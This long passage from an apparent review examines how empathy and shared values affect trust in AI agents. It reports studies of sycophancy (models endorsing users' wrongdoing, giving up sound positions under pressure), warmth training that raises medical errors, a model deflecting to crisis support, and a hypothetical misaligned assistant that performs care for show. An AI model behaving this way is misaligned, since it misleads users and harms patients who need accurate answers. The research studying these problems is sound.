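An agent that responds to feelings can misread them. Cramer and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of (in)accurate empathy and situational valence on attitudes towards robots*, showed 133 participants a video in which a robot responded to a person in a good or a bad situation. The robot's response matched the person's feelings, was neutral, or clashed with those feelings. Participants trusted the robot less when its response clashed.

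However, when the situation was bad, viewers thought the robot was more capable of empathy if it responded as though things were going well. Perhaps they took its cheerfulness as an attempt to console. Higher perceived empathy did not come with higher trust here, so a developer who optimised an assistant for perceived empathy could end up with one that people trust less.

Accuracy also mattered in an experiment on comfort. A program can respond more accurately when users pick their feelings from a short list, but then they cannot describe them in their own words. Bickmore and Schulman (2007) compared free expression with accurate responses, and accuracy did better on almost every measure. The study measured how comforted people felt and how attached they became to the agent, but not how much they trusted it. Language models have weakened the trade-off because users can now write freely and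 still receive a fitting answer.

But a language model can still misjudge how someone feels. The patient writing at two in the morning might mention that her sister is flying in on Wednesday. If the sister was coming because their mother had died of the same disease, and the assistant replied "How lovely to have family visiting!", the patient would have good reason to wonder what else it had misunderstood.

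### The same reply under a different name

Software can now write replies that pass for a person's, so researchers can keep the words the same and change only whether readers think a person or software wrote them. These experiments usually measure perceived empathy or the feeling of being heard, so they are mostly indirect evidence about trust.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports the largest set, nine studies with 6,282 people. In one experiment, according to Nautilus, the researchers asked 1,000 people to share a recent emotional experience, and told half that ChatGPT would reply and the other half that a person would. AI wrote every reply, but people who believed that a person had answered reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Across the nine studies, participants rated identical messages as more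 empathic, supportive and authentic if they thought a human had written them, according to the Hebrew University psychology department's announcement of the paper (2025). For an earlier version with five studies, *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that they reported only the results they liked.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, varied both who wrote a message and who was said to have written it, which separates the quality of the text from the effect of the label. Messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by humans, but believing that a message came from AI made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that these effects roughly cancelled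 out, since people who knew the true author felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

One explanation for why the author matters even when the words are the same is that people see AI as unable to feel, care or be invested in a relationship, and these qualities make support effective (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026). If a friend says she is sorry about the biopsy, the patient can also infer that she will probably ring on Thursday evening. The patient can't infer this when an assistant writes the same sentence. On this explanation, labelling the sentence as AI-written removes information it would otherwise have given, so the reaction is not mere prejudice.

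*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports the most useful experiment for the clinic. In it, 1,050 people rated advice that the researchers attributed to a human, to AI, or to a human working with AI. Readers rated the "AI" advice 0.27 standard deviations less empathic than the "human" advice and 0.28 less reliable. If you picked one reader from each of these two groups at random, the reader of the "human" advice would give the higher empathy rating about 58% of the time. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

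Advice from a human working with AI was rated no higher than advice from AI alone. A clinic therefore can't expect to recover the lost ratings by saying that a doctor has checked the assistant's replies, though it may have other good reasons to have a doctor check them. Hiding the use of AI also has limits. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which readers found replies presented as human less empathetic the more they suspected that AI had edited them. As people come to expect AI in more of their messages, they may value replies signed by a human less, including those that staff wrote without AI.

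Disclosing that an agent is artificial probably lowers people's initial trust in it without removing the trust gained through sympathy. The users of the blackjack character and the viewers of Johanson's healthcare robot could see that they were dealing with machines, and sympathy still raised their trust. The label experiments compare a sympathetic reply from a supposed human with the same reply from a supposed machine. A clinic that has already decided to use a chatbot and to say so is choosing between a sympathetic chatbot and a plain one, so experiments with visibly artificial agents are a better guide for it. To confirm that disclosure doesn't remove the gain, researchers would have to vary the label and the sympathy in the same experiment.

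### Kindness mistaken for competence

If empathetic behaviour makes an agent seem benevolent, some increase in trust makes sense, at least to people who think a machine's manner is evidence of what its designers are like. The increase is harder to defend if people also take the agent's sympathy as a sign that it is better at its job.

The blackjack experiment fits the first explanation, since people rated the empathic character as both more caring and more trustworthy. But it doesn't show that they trusted the character because it seemed caring. They may have liked it and therefore rated it higher on everything.

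The animal-naming experiment provides clearer evidence that ratings of ability change too. Eight of the eleven words in its questionnaire concern reliability and competence, and three concern comfort and security. After the failures, the robot that made excuses scored higher on both sets, by about 0.45 standard deviations on the competence words and 0.4 on the others, although every viewer had seen the same robot get the same pictures wrong. After the successes, the display lowered competence ratings instead. It therefore changed how much viewers concluded from the robot's performance, whether good or bad, rather than raising ratings in every case.

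In the medical-advice experiment, the AI label reduced perceived empathy and perceived reliability by almost the same amount. Readers may judge reliability partly by warmth, or the label may have lowered each rating separately, since someone can doubt a machine's compassion and its medical advice for different reasons.

Part of the difficulty is that some trust questionnaires also measure warmth. *People's responses to autonomous and adaptive systems* (Cramer, 2010) reproduces two trust scales from what appears to be the experiment with the accurate and inaccurate robot. On the dependability scale, people rate whether the robot was capable, knowledgeable and reliable. On the credibility scale, they place it between pairs of opposites that include "warm" and "cold" as well as "expert" and "inexpert". A sympathetic robot will score higher on the credibility scale because it seems warm, even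 if people are no more willing to depend on it. The total score alone doesn't show whether people thought the robot was warmer, more expert or both.

People also attribute motives to systems that do very little to suggest them. In another experiment in Cramer's thesis, a system sent messages to participants searching a building for chemical containers. Some got plain instructions such as "Do not enter room 5", while others also got a remark about how they must be feeling. When asked afterwards what the system cared about most, 33 of the 50 participants chose their own safety and nine chose the building or the machines. A sympathetic tone may therefore add to a belief in the system's benevolence that many people already hold.

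### Ratings, reliance and repeated use

Most of the evidence so far consists of ratings by people who had nothing at stake. Tsumura and Yamada paid their participants between 40 and 65 yen, less than half a US dollar, and the participants lost nothing when the robot misidentified an animal. They never had to depend on the agent, so their ratings are better understood as first impressions of its character and skill.

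How much people rely on an agent can differ from how much they say they trust it. Kahr and colleagues studied people who repeatedly received advice from an AI system on legal decisions. According to Tsumura and Yamada, a more accurate system increased the trust people reported, but the trust they showed in their behaviour remained stable. The experiment varied accuracy, not empathy, but it gives a reason to doubt that a five-point rise on a questionnaire will change what people do.

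Empathy ratings also seem to be a poor guide to whom people turn to for support. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes that most earlier experiments had assigned people to a human or an AI. When people could choose, they preferred a human, even though they rated the AI's empathy higher. Choosing someone for support is different from relying on medical advice, where a patient may care more about accuracy than about who is listening.

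An experimenter can measure reliance directly only by giving people something to accept or refuse. In the search for chemical containers in Cramer's thesis, participants could follow or ignore each message, including a final order to leave the building, and the system asked whether they had left. A study of the health assistant could similarly record whether patients rang the nurse and kept taking their tablets.

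The effect of empathy on trust may also change over time. Mayer and colleagues expected perceived benevolence to matter more as two parties get to know each other, which would make empathy more valuable. But an agent that uses the same sympathetic phrase every night could become irritating. In the animal experiment, the benefit was as large after the second failure as after the first, though five rounds is a very short test. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people gained emotional and relational benefits from opening up in a 25-minute conversation whether they believed their partner was a human or an AI, which suggests that the penalty for being a machine may shrink during longer contact.

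Evidence over longer periods is mostly about outcomes other than trust. Leite and colleagues placed a robot with a model of empathy in a primary school. According to Tsumura and Yamada's summary, the children felt more supported by it and became more engaged over repeated meetings. But children who enjoy a robot's company will not necessarily rely on its advice, and the results may not apply to adults making medical decisions.

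### When the effect appears, vanishes and reverses

Empathetic behaviour is most likely to raise trust when it responds appropriately to something that has happened to the user, even if the agent is plainly a machine. Empathetic behaviour probably also helps more after the agent has made a mistake, though the best evidence for this comes from a robot that made excuses for its mistakes.

The effect on trust is smaller or absent when the agent expresses emotion about itself or only announces a friendly relationship. Averages can also hide the effect, as they did with the animal-naming robot, because gains in trust after failures offset losses after successes. When people can see how well an agent performs, they give its performance much more weight than its manner.

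Trust falls when the agent misreads the person, and a display of empathy that helps after a failure may hurt after a success. The clinic's assistant should therefore probably limit its sympathy to what the patient has told it. "Waiting for a biopsy is frightening" is safe, because she has written that she can't sleep and is sure it is cancer. "You must be relieved that it's nearly over" is a guess, and a plain answer about the tablets would be better than a wrong guess.

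## Does an empathetic agent deserve the trust it gains?

An agent deserves trust if it has good aims and is competent. Its kindness is weak evidence of good aims, because an agent with the wrong aims can sound just as kind. Training a language model to be warmer can also reduce its competence, making it wrong more often and more likely to agree with a user's mistakes. Later experiments suggest that developers can avoid much of this damage, but usually only if they set out to.

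### How much a kind reply reveals

Suppose the patient knows nothing about the clinic's assistant, so she thinks it is equally likely to be aligned with her interests or misaligned because the clinic rewards it for keeping conversations short. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that aligned assistants sound caring 95% of the time and misaligned ones 90%. Among 100 assistants of each kind, 95 aligned and 90 misaligned ones would sound caring. A caring reply should therefore raise her estimate that the assistant is aligned only from 50% to 95 out of 185, or about 51%.

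If only 20% of misaligned assistants could sound caring, the same reply would raise her belief to 83%. Sounding caring is evidence of alignment only if misaligned agents find it harder to do than aligned ones. Human sympathy often meets this condition. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient for an hour could have done something else, and an indifferent nurse probably would have. A language model gives up nothing by writing a sympathetic sentence, and its developers can train it to write such sentences separately from the rest of its behavior.

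Hearing the same kindness every night doesn't help much either, because the same training or the same line in the prompt produces all the replies. If ten caring replies were independent, they would raise her belief to 63%.

A patient would learn more about whether an assistant is aligned from behaviour that reduces a misaligned assistant's reward. For example, an assistant rewarded for short conversations loses some reward whenever it asks about missed doses or sends her to the night nurse. If aligned assistants did this 80% of the time and misaligned ones 20%, seeing it once would raise her confidence that the assistant is aligned from 50% to 80%. Developers could also train an assistant to do this for show, but it would still be checking whether she takes her tablets.

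### Five models, before and after warmth training

The patient needs a correct answer about her blood thinner, whatever the assistant's aims. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmth makes correct answers less likely. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the new versions came across as warmer.

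Both versions of each model then answered questions from four standard tests covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions as something a person might ask about a relative. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.43 points.

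Some of the errors could be dangerous. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a short summary of the study, gives the example of a question about whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might reply that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

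The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. Warmth training did more harm in some of these conditions than in others:

| What the user's message contained | Rise in errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| A remark expressing admiration for the model | 5.2 |
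| A remark expressing any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| A remark expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief, with or without a personal remark | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness accounts for most of the effect of emotion, since anger and happiness made no significant difference. The experiment did not include fear, which the patient feels, but her message otherwise resembles the worst conditions because she is distressed and has told the assistant she is sure it is cancer.

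The article's abstract gives a larger rise, of "+10 to +30 percentage points", which seems inconsistent with an average of 7.43. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gave separate results for each model and type of message. Llama-8B lost only a quarter of a point on plain questions, while Qwen-32B lost 27.5 points when a sad user stated a false belief. Most losses above 10 points came from Qwen-32B and Mistral-Small. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five, typically lost between 2 and 8. The abstract's figure therefore fits the combinations of model and message with large losses, not the typical case.

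The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), adds to the confusion by referring to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model's error rate rises by 7 percentage points, from 10% to 17%, it makes 70 per cent more mistakes. The average relative increase across the four tests was about 60 per cent.

### Ruling out other causes

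Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with its tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four further checks.

They first tested whether the warm models had lost general ability. These models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on school mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The models had apparently kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in open conversation.

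Reply length could also have contributed to the effect, because warm replies were shorter (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877) and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct and unemotional. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and the type of message. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons. If fine-tuning on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have become less accurate too. However, the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways, such as stating the main point more plainly.

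In their preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues also prompted unmodified models to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent than those of training. The warm prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a false belief, but it raised Llama-70B's accuracy on plain questions by more than 4 points. A clinic that adds "acknowledge the patient's feelings" to its prompt therefore can't tell from these results whether accuracy will suffer.

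These checks are good evidence that this kind of warmth training caused the errors. They don't show that every way of making a model warm would cause them, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that it would. Companies may train their products more carefully, and messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a false belief may be rare, though they are probably more common at a clinic.

### A challenge to the result

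Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the *Nature* study lacked a neutral comparison, in which a model trains on the same conversations with the replies left as they were. They built one, using 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about eight billion parameters each. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and eight billion is small by current standards.)

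Training on the untouched replies lowered scores at least as much as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on school mathematics after training on untouched replies, but gained 2 with warm ones. On common misconceptions it lost 9 points either way. A DeepSeek model lost 14 points on general knowledge with untouched replies and 5 with warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that scores fell mainly because the models were trained on long chats but tested mostly on single factual questions.

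This shows that fine-tuning can harm a small model even without adding warmth. It does not explain why the warm and cold versions of much larger models performed differently in the *Nature* study after training on the same conversations. The tests also differed, because Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the medical and misconception questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words. A model that has to pick an option cannot soften a correction or partly agree with the user. The *Nature* study also found almost no loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the results conflict less than the titles suggest.

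Another experiment in the same paper is more encouraging. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests and wrote two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout, and the other varied in tone by task (direct for mathematics, firm where a user was seeking agreement, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support). Even when trained on the uniformly warm replies, none of the three models lost more than 3 points on general knowledge, misconceptions or medical exam questions, so warmth need not reduce factual accuracy much.

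Honesty under pressure was less robust. One test checks whether a model, when pushed, contradicts what it otherwise gives as its own view. After uniformly warm training, scores on this test fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. When the tone was matched to the task, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the other gained 20. No kind of training reduced sycophancy much. At best, Llama avoided agreeing with the user in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%.

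Emotional messages can also worsen the answers of models that haven't been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added an emotional remark to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. An assistant could likewise respond to the patient's distress without answering her question about her blood thinner.

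### Who teaches the model to agree

Sycophancy can also come from the people whose reactions a model learns from. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with simulated users, rewarding it for how good the user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half.

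They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum readers had found half of the posters at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of those at fault that they were not in the wrong, and named no fault of theirs. Training without any validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, so training with half the users seeking validation would bring it to roughly 50%.

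This could have happened because the model lost its ability to tell who was at fault, or because it became more lenient with everybody. Zhang and colleagues separated these explanations with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the model clears, F the share of at-fault posters whom it clears, and z a function that converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Two quantities then describe the model's behaviour:

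- Discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how differently the model treats the two groups.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how strict it is with both.

As the share of validation-seekers rose, the model's decision criterion (c) fell, but its sensitivity (d′) did not. The model could still tell good cases from bad ones as well as before, but it had a lower threshold for approving them.

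Asking for honesty gave posters almost no protection against being wrongly cleared of fault. Undeserved clearance rose 11 points for those who asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, compared with 13 points for those who made no request. The model wasn't given each user's goal during training, so it learned a single standard for all of them. When the researchers included that information, the model cleared nearly everyone who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others.

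The results come from one main model and simulated people, although a second model behaved similarly. They suggest that rewarding an agent for making people feel better doesn't inevitably make it sycophantic, since the model's sycophancy stayed at its original level when no user wanted false reassurance. But many real users do want it. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard tests of empathy and sycophancy didn't detect the change, so a developer could make a model more lenient without noticing.

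### Newer models, and ways to keep both

The models in the *Nature* study date from 2024. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to measure whether a model can be supportive and truthful in the same conversation. They did not train the models to be warmer, so their work doesn't repeat the earlier experiment.

A simulated user talks with the model for ten turns, repeats requests, mentions personal troubles and pushes back. An automated judge then scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and for what the researchers call calibrated validation. A model fails on sycophancy if, for example, it gives up a sound position because the user insists. It fails on calibrated validation if it ignores or distorts what the user has shared, or overrides the user's choices. Because the scores are separate, a model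 doesn't lose marks on honesty for saying it understands why someone is upset.

Under an ordinary prompt, sycophancy failures ranged from 26% of conversations for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models still have this problem, although these percentages overstate how often it occurs in everyday use because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke it. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a clinic that tests its assistant with single questions would miss most of them.

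Pulipaka and colleagues then instructed the models to prioritise accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27% to 3%, and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. But their replies also became colder. Gemini's failures to respond properly to what people had shared rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 1.8% to 12.8%.

A more careful prompt, which asked for firmness about facts and proportionate warmth, avoided most of this trade-off in the four models that received it. It cut sycophancy failures by roughly half or more, to 8% for GPT-6 Astra and 25% for Gemini, without raising validation failures above their original level. The prompt that asked only for accuracy still produced fewer sycophancy failures, by 5 to 18 points. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the careful prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

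Other methods act on the model's internals or its training, with mixed results. *Steering* shifts a model's internal activity along a direction that researchers have linked to a trait. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers removed the sycophancy component from the warmth direction. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method that made every model warmer and safer than its original, with a modest drop on MMLU.

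*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 models playing characters and found that, in nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. Yet models were often less sycophantic when playing a character than when not playing one. An agreeable manner makes sycophancy more likely but does not guarantee it, so developers can try to reduce sycophancy while keeping the agreeable manner.

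They have reason to try, because a cold assistant also fails people. If the patient writes that she is terrified and gets only a sentence about dosage, she may close the chat before she mentions the missed tablets. AI-written support can make people feel heard, and that has value at two in the morning even if it doesn't improve her treatment. A good nurse would tell her not to change the dose and would also notice that she is frightened, and these experiments don't rule out a model doing both.

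### When agreement earns trust

Evidence suggests that people trust an agent more when it is sycophantic, which makes sycophancy a bigger problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

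In these experiments, people trusted the chatbot more when it was less trustworthy. They couldn't compare its verdict with a neutral one, and to someone in the middle of a quarrel, "you did nothing wrong" probably sounds like good judgement. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never spoke to the chatbot. Companies that measure satisfaction or repeat use would see those measures improve but wouldn't see the harm. The experiments varied the chatbot's agreement with people, not its empathy, so they don't show that a sympathetic agent that disagrees with people would mislead them.

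Willingness to return can turn into dependence, where people feel they need the agent or let it replace other company. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have different kinds of conversation. Voice initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with others. Those who trusted it more also tended to be more dependent on it.

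The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants largely chose how much to use the chatbot. Heavy use may therefore have caused loneliness, resulted from it, or both. An engaging voice is also not the same as empathy. A companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. Average effects can therefore look harmless even when a few people become seriously dependent.

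For the clinic, the danger is limited as long as patients use the assistant only for a few nights before a procedure. It would be greater if a patient came to prefer the assistant to her husband or the nurse, who can notice that she looks unwell.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think this question rests on a mistake because machines are the wrong sort of thing to trust. Safdari (2024) disagrees in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* and divides their case into three arguments.

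According to the conceptual argument, trust is reliance plus something machines lack, such as goodwill or the capacity to act as an agent. The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is about whether trust requires more than reliance in this way. If trust is just a willingness to depend on an agent at some risk, it doesn't, and the patient can trust her assistant. But if the assistant has no goodwill, she should judge it by its competence and by what she knows of the people who built it and run it.

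Another argument, from experience, is that machines disappoint people but don't betray them, so by Baier's test people don't trust machines. This is partly a claim about psychology, and it may not hold for everyone. A man who has confided in a chatbot for a year and then finds that it has passed on his secrets might well feel betrayed, though perhaps by the company rather than the chatbot.

According to the argument from harm, trusting relations with machines would be dangerous and we should prevent them. The experiments on sycophancy give this argument some support, but it fits awkwardly with the conceptual argument that such relations are impossible, since there is no need to prevent something that can't happen. Someone who accepts both arguments has to say that people can adopt a trusting attitude towards machines but that the attitude is always misplaced.

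Safdari replies that trust in machines begins with empathy rather than a judgement of reliability. People first relate to the machine empathetically and come to treat it as a sort of minded other, which he calls an "otheroid". Trust can then grow through a rich history of interaction. In this account the person empathises with the machine, so the machine doesn't have to understand anyone.

This is a plausible description of how people come to trust chatbots, but it leaves open whether they should. A history of interactions helps justify trust only if it includes tests the agent could have failed. After thirty nights of kind replies, the patient can expect another kind reply the next night. If she instead checks ten of the assistant's answers about medication with a nurse and all ten are correct, she has learned something about its ability. This evidence is limited, though, because an assistant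 that was wrong a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten checks.

A company can also replace a model between conversations while keeping its name and manner, so a user's past experience with it can suddenly stop being a good guide, which rarely happens with a friend of ten years. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy. Anyone who trusted the chatbot before the update had based that trust on a different version.

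## Do people trust an agent more when it shares their values?

People report more trust in agents that seem to share their values. Shared values may also be a better reason for trust than kind words, which reveal little about what an agent is built to promote. In one experiment, a robot adviser gained trust by learning what each person cared about and changing its advice to fit. Adapting in this way brought no extra trust when the robot started with a good guess about what people wanted, and people did not do measurably better at the task in either case.

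### Similarity ratings and trust ratings

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, gave each of 89 participants five agents. Participants first completed a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, benevolence, achievement and self-direction. The researchers ranked each person's ten values and built one agent around each successive pair, from the top two to the bottom two. Participants then imagined entering a building to save a hostage, and each agent in turn gave them advice. All five reported the same traces of gunpowder and recommended armour, but each added something to express its values. For example, an agent built around security and self-direction told the participant to hand the kidnapper over to the police, but let them choose their own equipment.

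After each piece of advice, participants rated how similar the agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it. The two ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.46, which means that, leaving ties aside, the case with the higher similarity rating also had the higher trust rating in about 73% of pairs. Similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust (r² = 0.308), and predictions of trust based on it were typically off by about one point on a five-point scale. When participants had to pick one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust.

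The researchers built the agents from each person's profile to show that similarity causes trust. But participants rated the agent with their third and fourth values as more similar to themselves than the agent with their top two. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore dropped the five categories and analysed only the ratings. This leaves a correlation between the similarity and trust ratings that the same person gave about the same advice. Someone who liked the advice may have given higher ratings for both. The analysis also pooled everyone's ratings, so people who give high marks to everything would strengthen the correlation.

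Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire measured values in general, while participants judged the agents by the values that matter in a hostage rescue. When the second agent beat the first, it had most often expressed stimulation, benevolence and security, while the first had most often expressed self-direction, universalism and achievement. The same could happen at the clinic, where a patient may value her independence above almost everything and still want someone to tell her exactly what to do about her blood thinner. Participants may also have seen different values in the advice from those the researchers intended, since even the researchers needed three rounds to agree on the wording.

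The group seems not to have tried this manipulation again. The later user studies in Mehrotra's (2024) thesis, *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, concern predictive policing and explanations that show an agent's integrity. The integrity study, *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, tests whether people's trust is appropriate, which is a better question than whether it is high. Value similarity may not make trust more appropriate, although *I Don't Know* (2026), a paper about language models that signal their uncertainty, repeats the claim that people tend to trust appropriately when a system's values resemble theirs. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary both the quality of the advice and the similarity of the values. The hostage study couldn't show whether similarity helps people recognise a bad adviser, because all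 five agents had the same facts.

### When researchers set the match

In *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) succeeded in varying how well advisers' values matched participants' own by showing participants the match. Their second experiment gave 116 young adults charts comparing their own Schwartz values with those of two advisers, one a close match and the other a poor one. Half the participants saw two AI advisers and half saw two human ones. Participants then imagined making decisions in finance, healthcare and human resources, and reported whose advice they would seek and adopt.

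Participants strongly preferred the adviser whose values were closer to their own. When they were adopting advice from AI advisers, their average preference was 1.63 standard deviations from indifference, a very large effect. The effect was about as large for factual questions as for questions of value, although shared values are a poor guide to who has the facts right. On questions of value, matching values mattered less when the adviser was an AI than when it was human, and Li and Xu worry that people are less alert to an AI's values where those values matter. But the experiment probably exaggerates the preference, because participants knew nothing else about the two advisers, the charts made the researchers' interest fairly obvious, and the decisions had no consequences for participants.

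In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose who should receive a kidney. People decided either without an AI or with recommendations from one whose ethical values were similar or dissimilar to their own. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their minds more often if its values were similar to theirs. However, the dissimilar AI had a larger effect on decisions overall.

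These results are compatible because a dissimilar adviser disagrees more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a similar AI disagrees with someone in 10 cases out of 100 and changes 4 decisions, while a dissimilar one disagrees in 60 and changes 15. The similar AI changes the person's decision in 40% of disagreements and the dissimilar one in 25%, but the dissimilar one changes almost four times as many decisions overall. Narayanan and colleagues also found that the effect came from the values displayed in the recommendations, not from people perceiving the AI as similar. A questionnaire about perceived similarity, like the one in the hostage study, could therefore miss this effect.

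*Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) also studied value similarity, but with language-model agents instead of people. Pairs of agents with assigned values talked and then rated their trust in each other. Pairs with more similar values gave higher ratings. This may only reproduce a pattern in the human writing that language models learn from, in which like-minded people tend to get on.

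### Agreeing on the answer, or on the reasons

An adviser can share someone's values and still recommend something else. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people three AI advisers built from their Schwartz questionnaires, and eight everyday dilemmas. In one, a person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For a participant who ranked benevolence above achievement, the advisers replied as follows:

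- One matched both the decision and the reasons, and recommended going because being there shows care for the friend.
- One matched only the decision, and recommended going because it would strengthen the participant's reputation.
- One matched only the reasons, and recommended staying at home because a friendship also lasts longer if you don't overextend yourself.

When participants chose whom they would ask about such a dilemma, they picked the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31%, and the one that shared only their decision 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative grounded in what they care about. If so, an agent may not have to agree with people's decisions for them to seek its advice, which would ease worries about sycophancy.

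Vote splitting could also explain the result, because two of the three advisers recommended the same option and divided the support of people who wanted it. If participants had ignored the reasons and divided evenly over the decision, the adviser recommending the other option would have received 50% of the votes and the others 25% each. The researchers also inferred the "matching" decision from the questionnaire, but a person who ranks benevolence first may still want to stay at home and prepare. A fourth adviser who recommended the other option for the other set of reasons would have helped to separate these possibilities.

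Participants no longer clearly preferred any one adviser when they considered the same three for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job candidates. They refused all three more often when the adviser would do more, from 12% of cases when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message for them to check and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The consulting and acting figures are comparable because they come from the same six tasks. People whose values were more sharply ranked also refused more often to consult an adviser or let it draft, even though they had the clearest profiles for an adviser to match.

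If trust means being willing to depend on an agent when something could go wrong, these refusals measure it better than the choice among advisers does. One reason people refuse may be that agreeing with an agent now gives them little assurance that they will agree with it later. *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people, in which even participants who agreed with an artificial adviser's moral decision expected more future disagreement with it than with a human adviser.

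### A model of trust, one recommendation at a time

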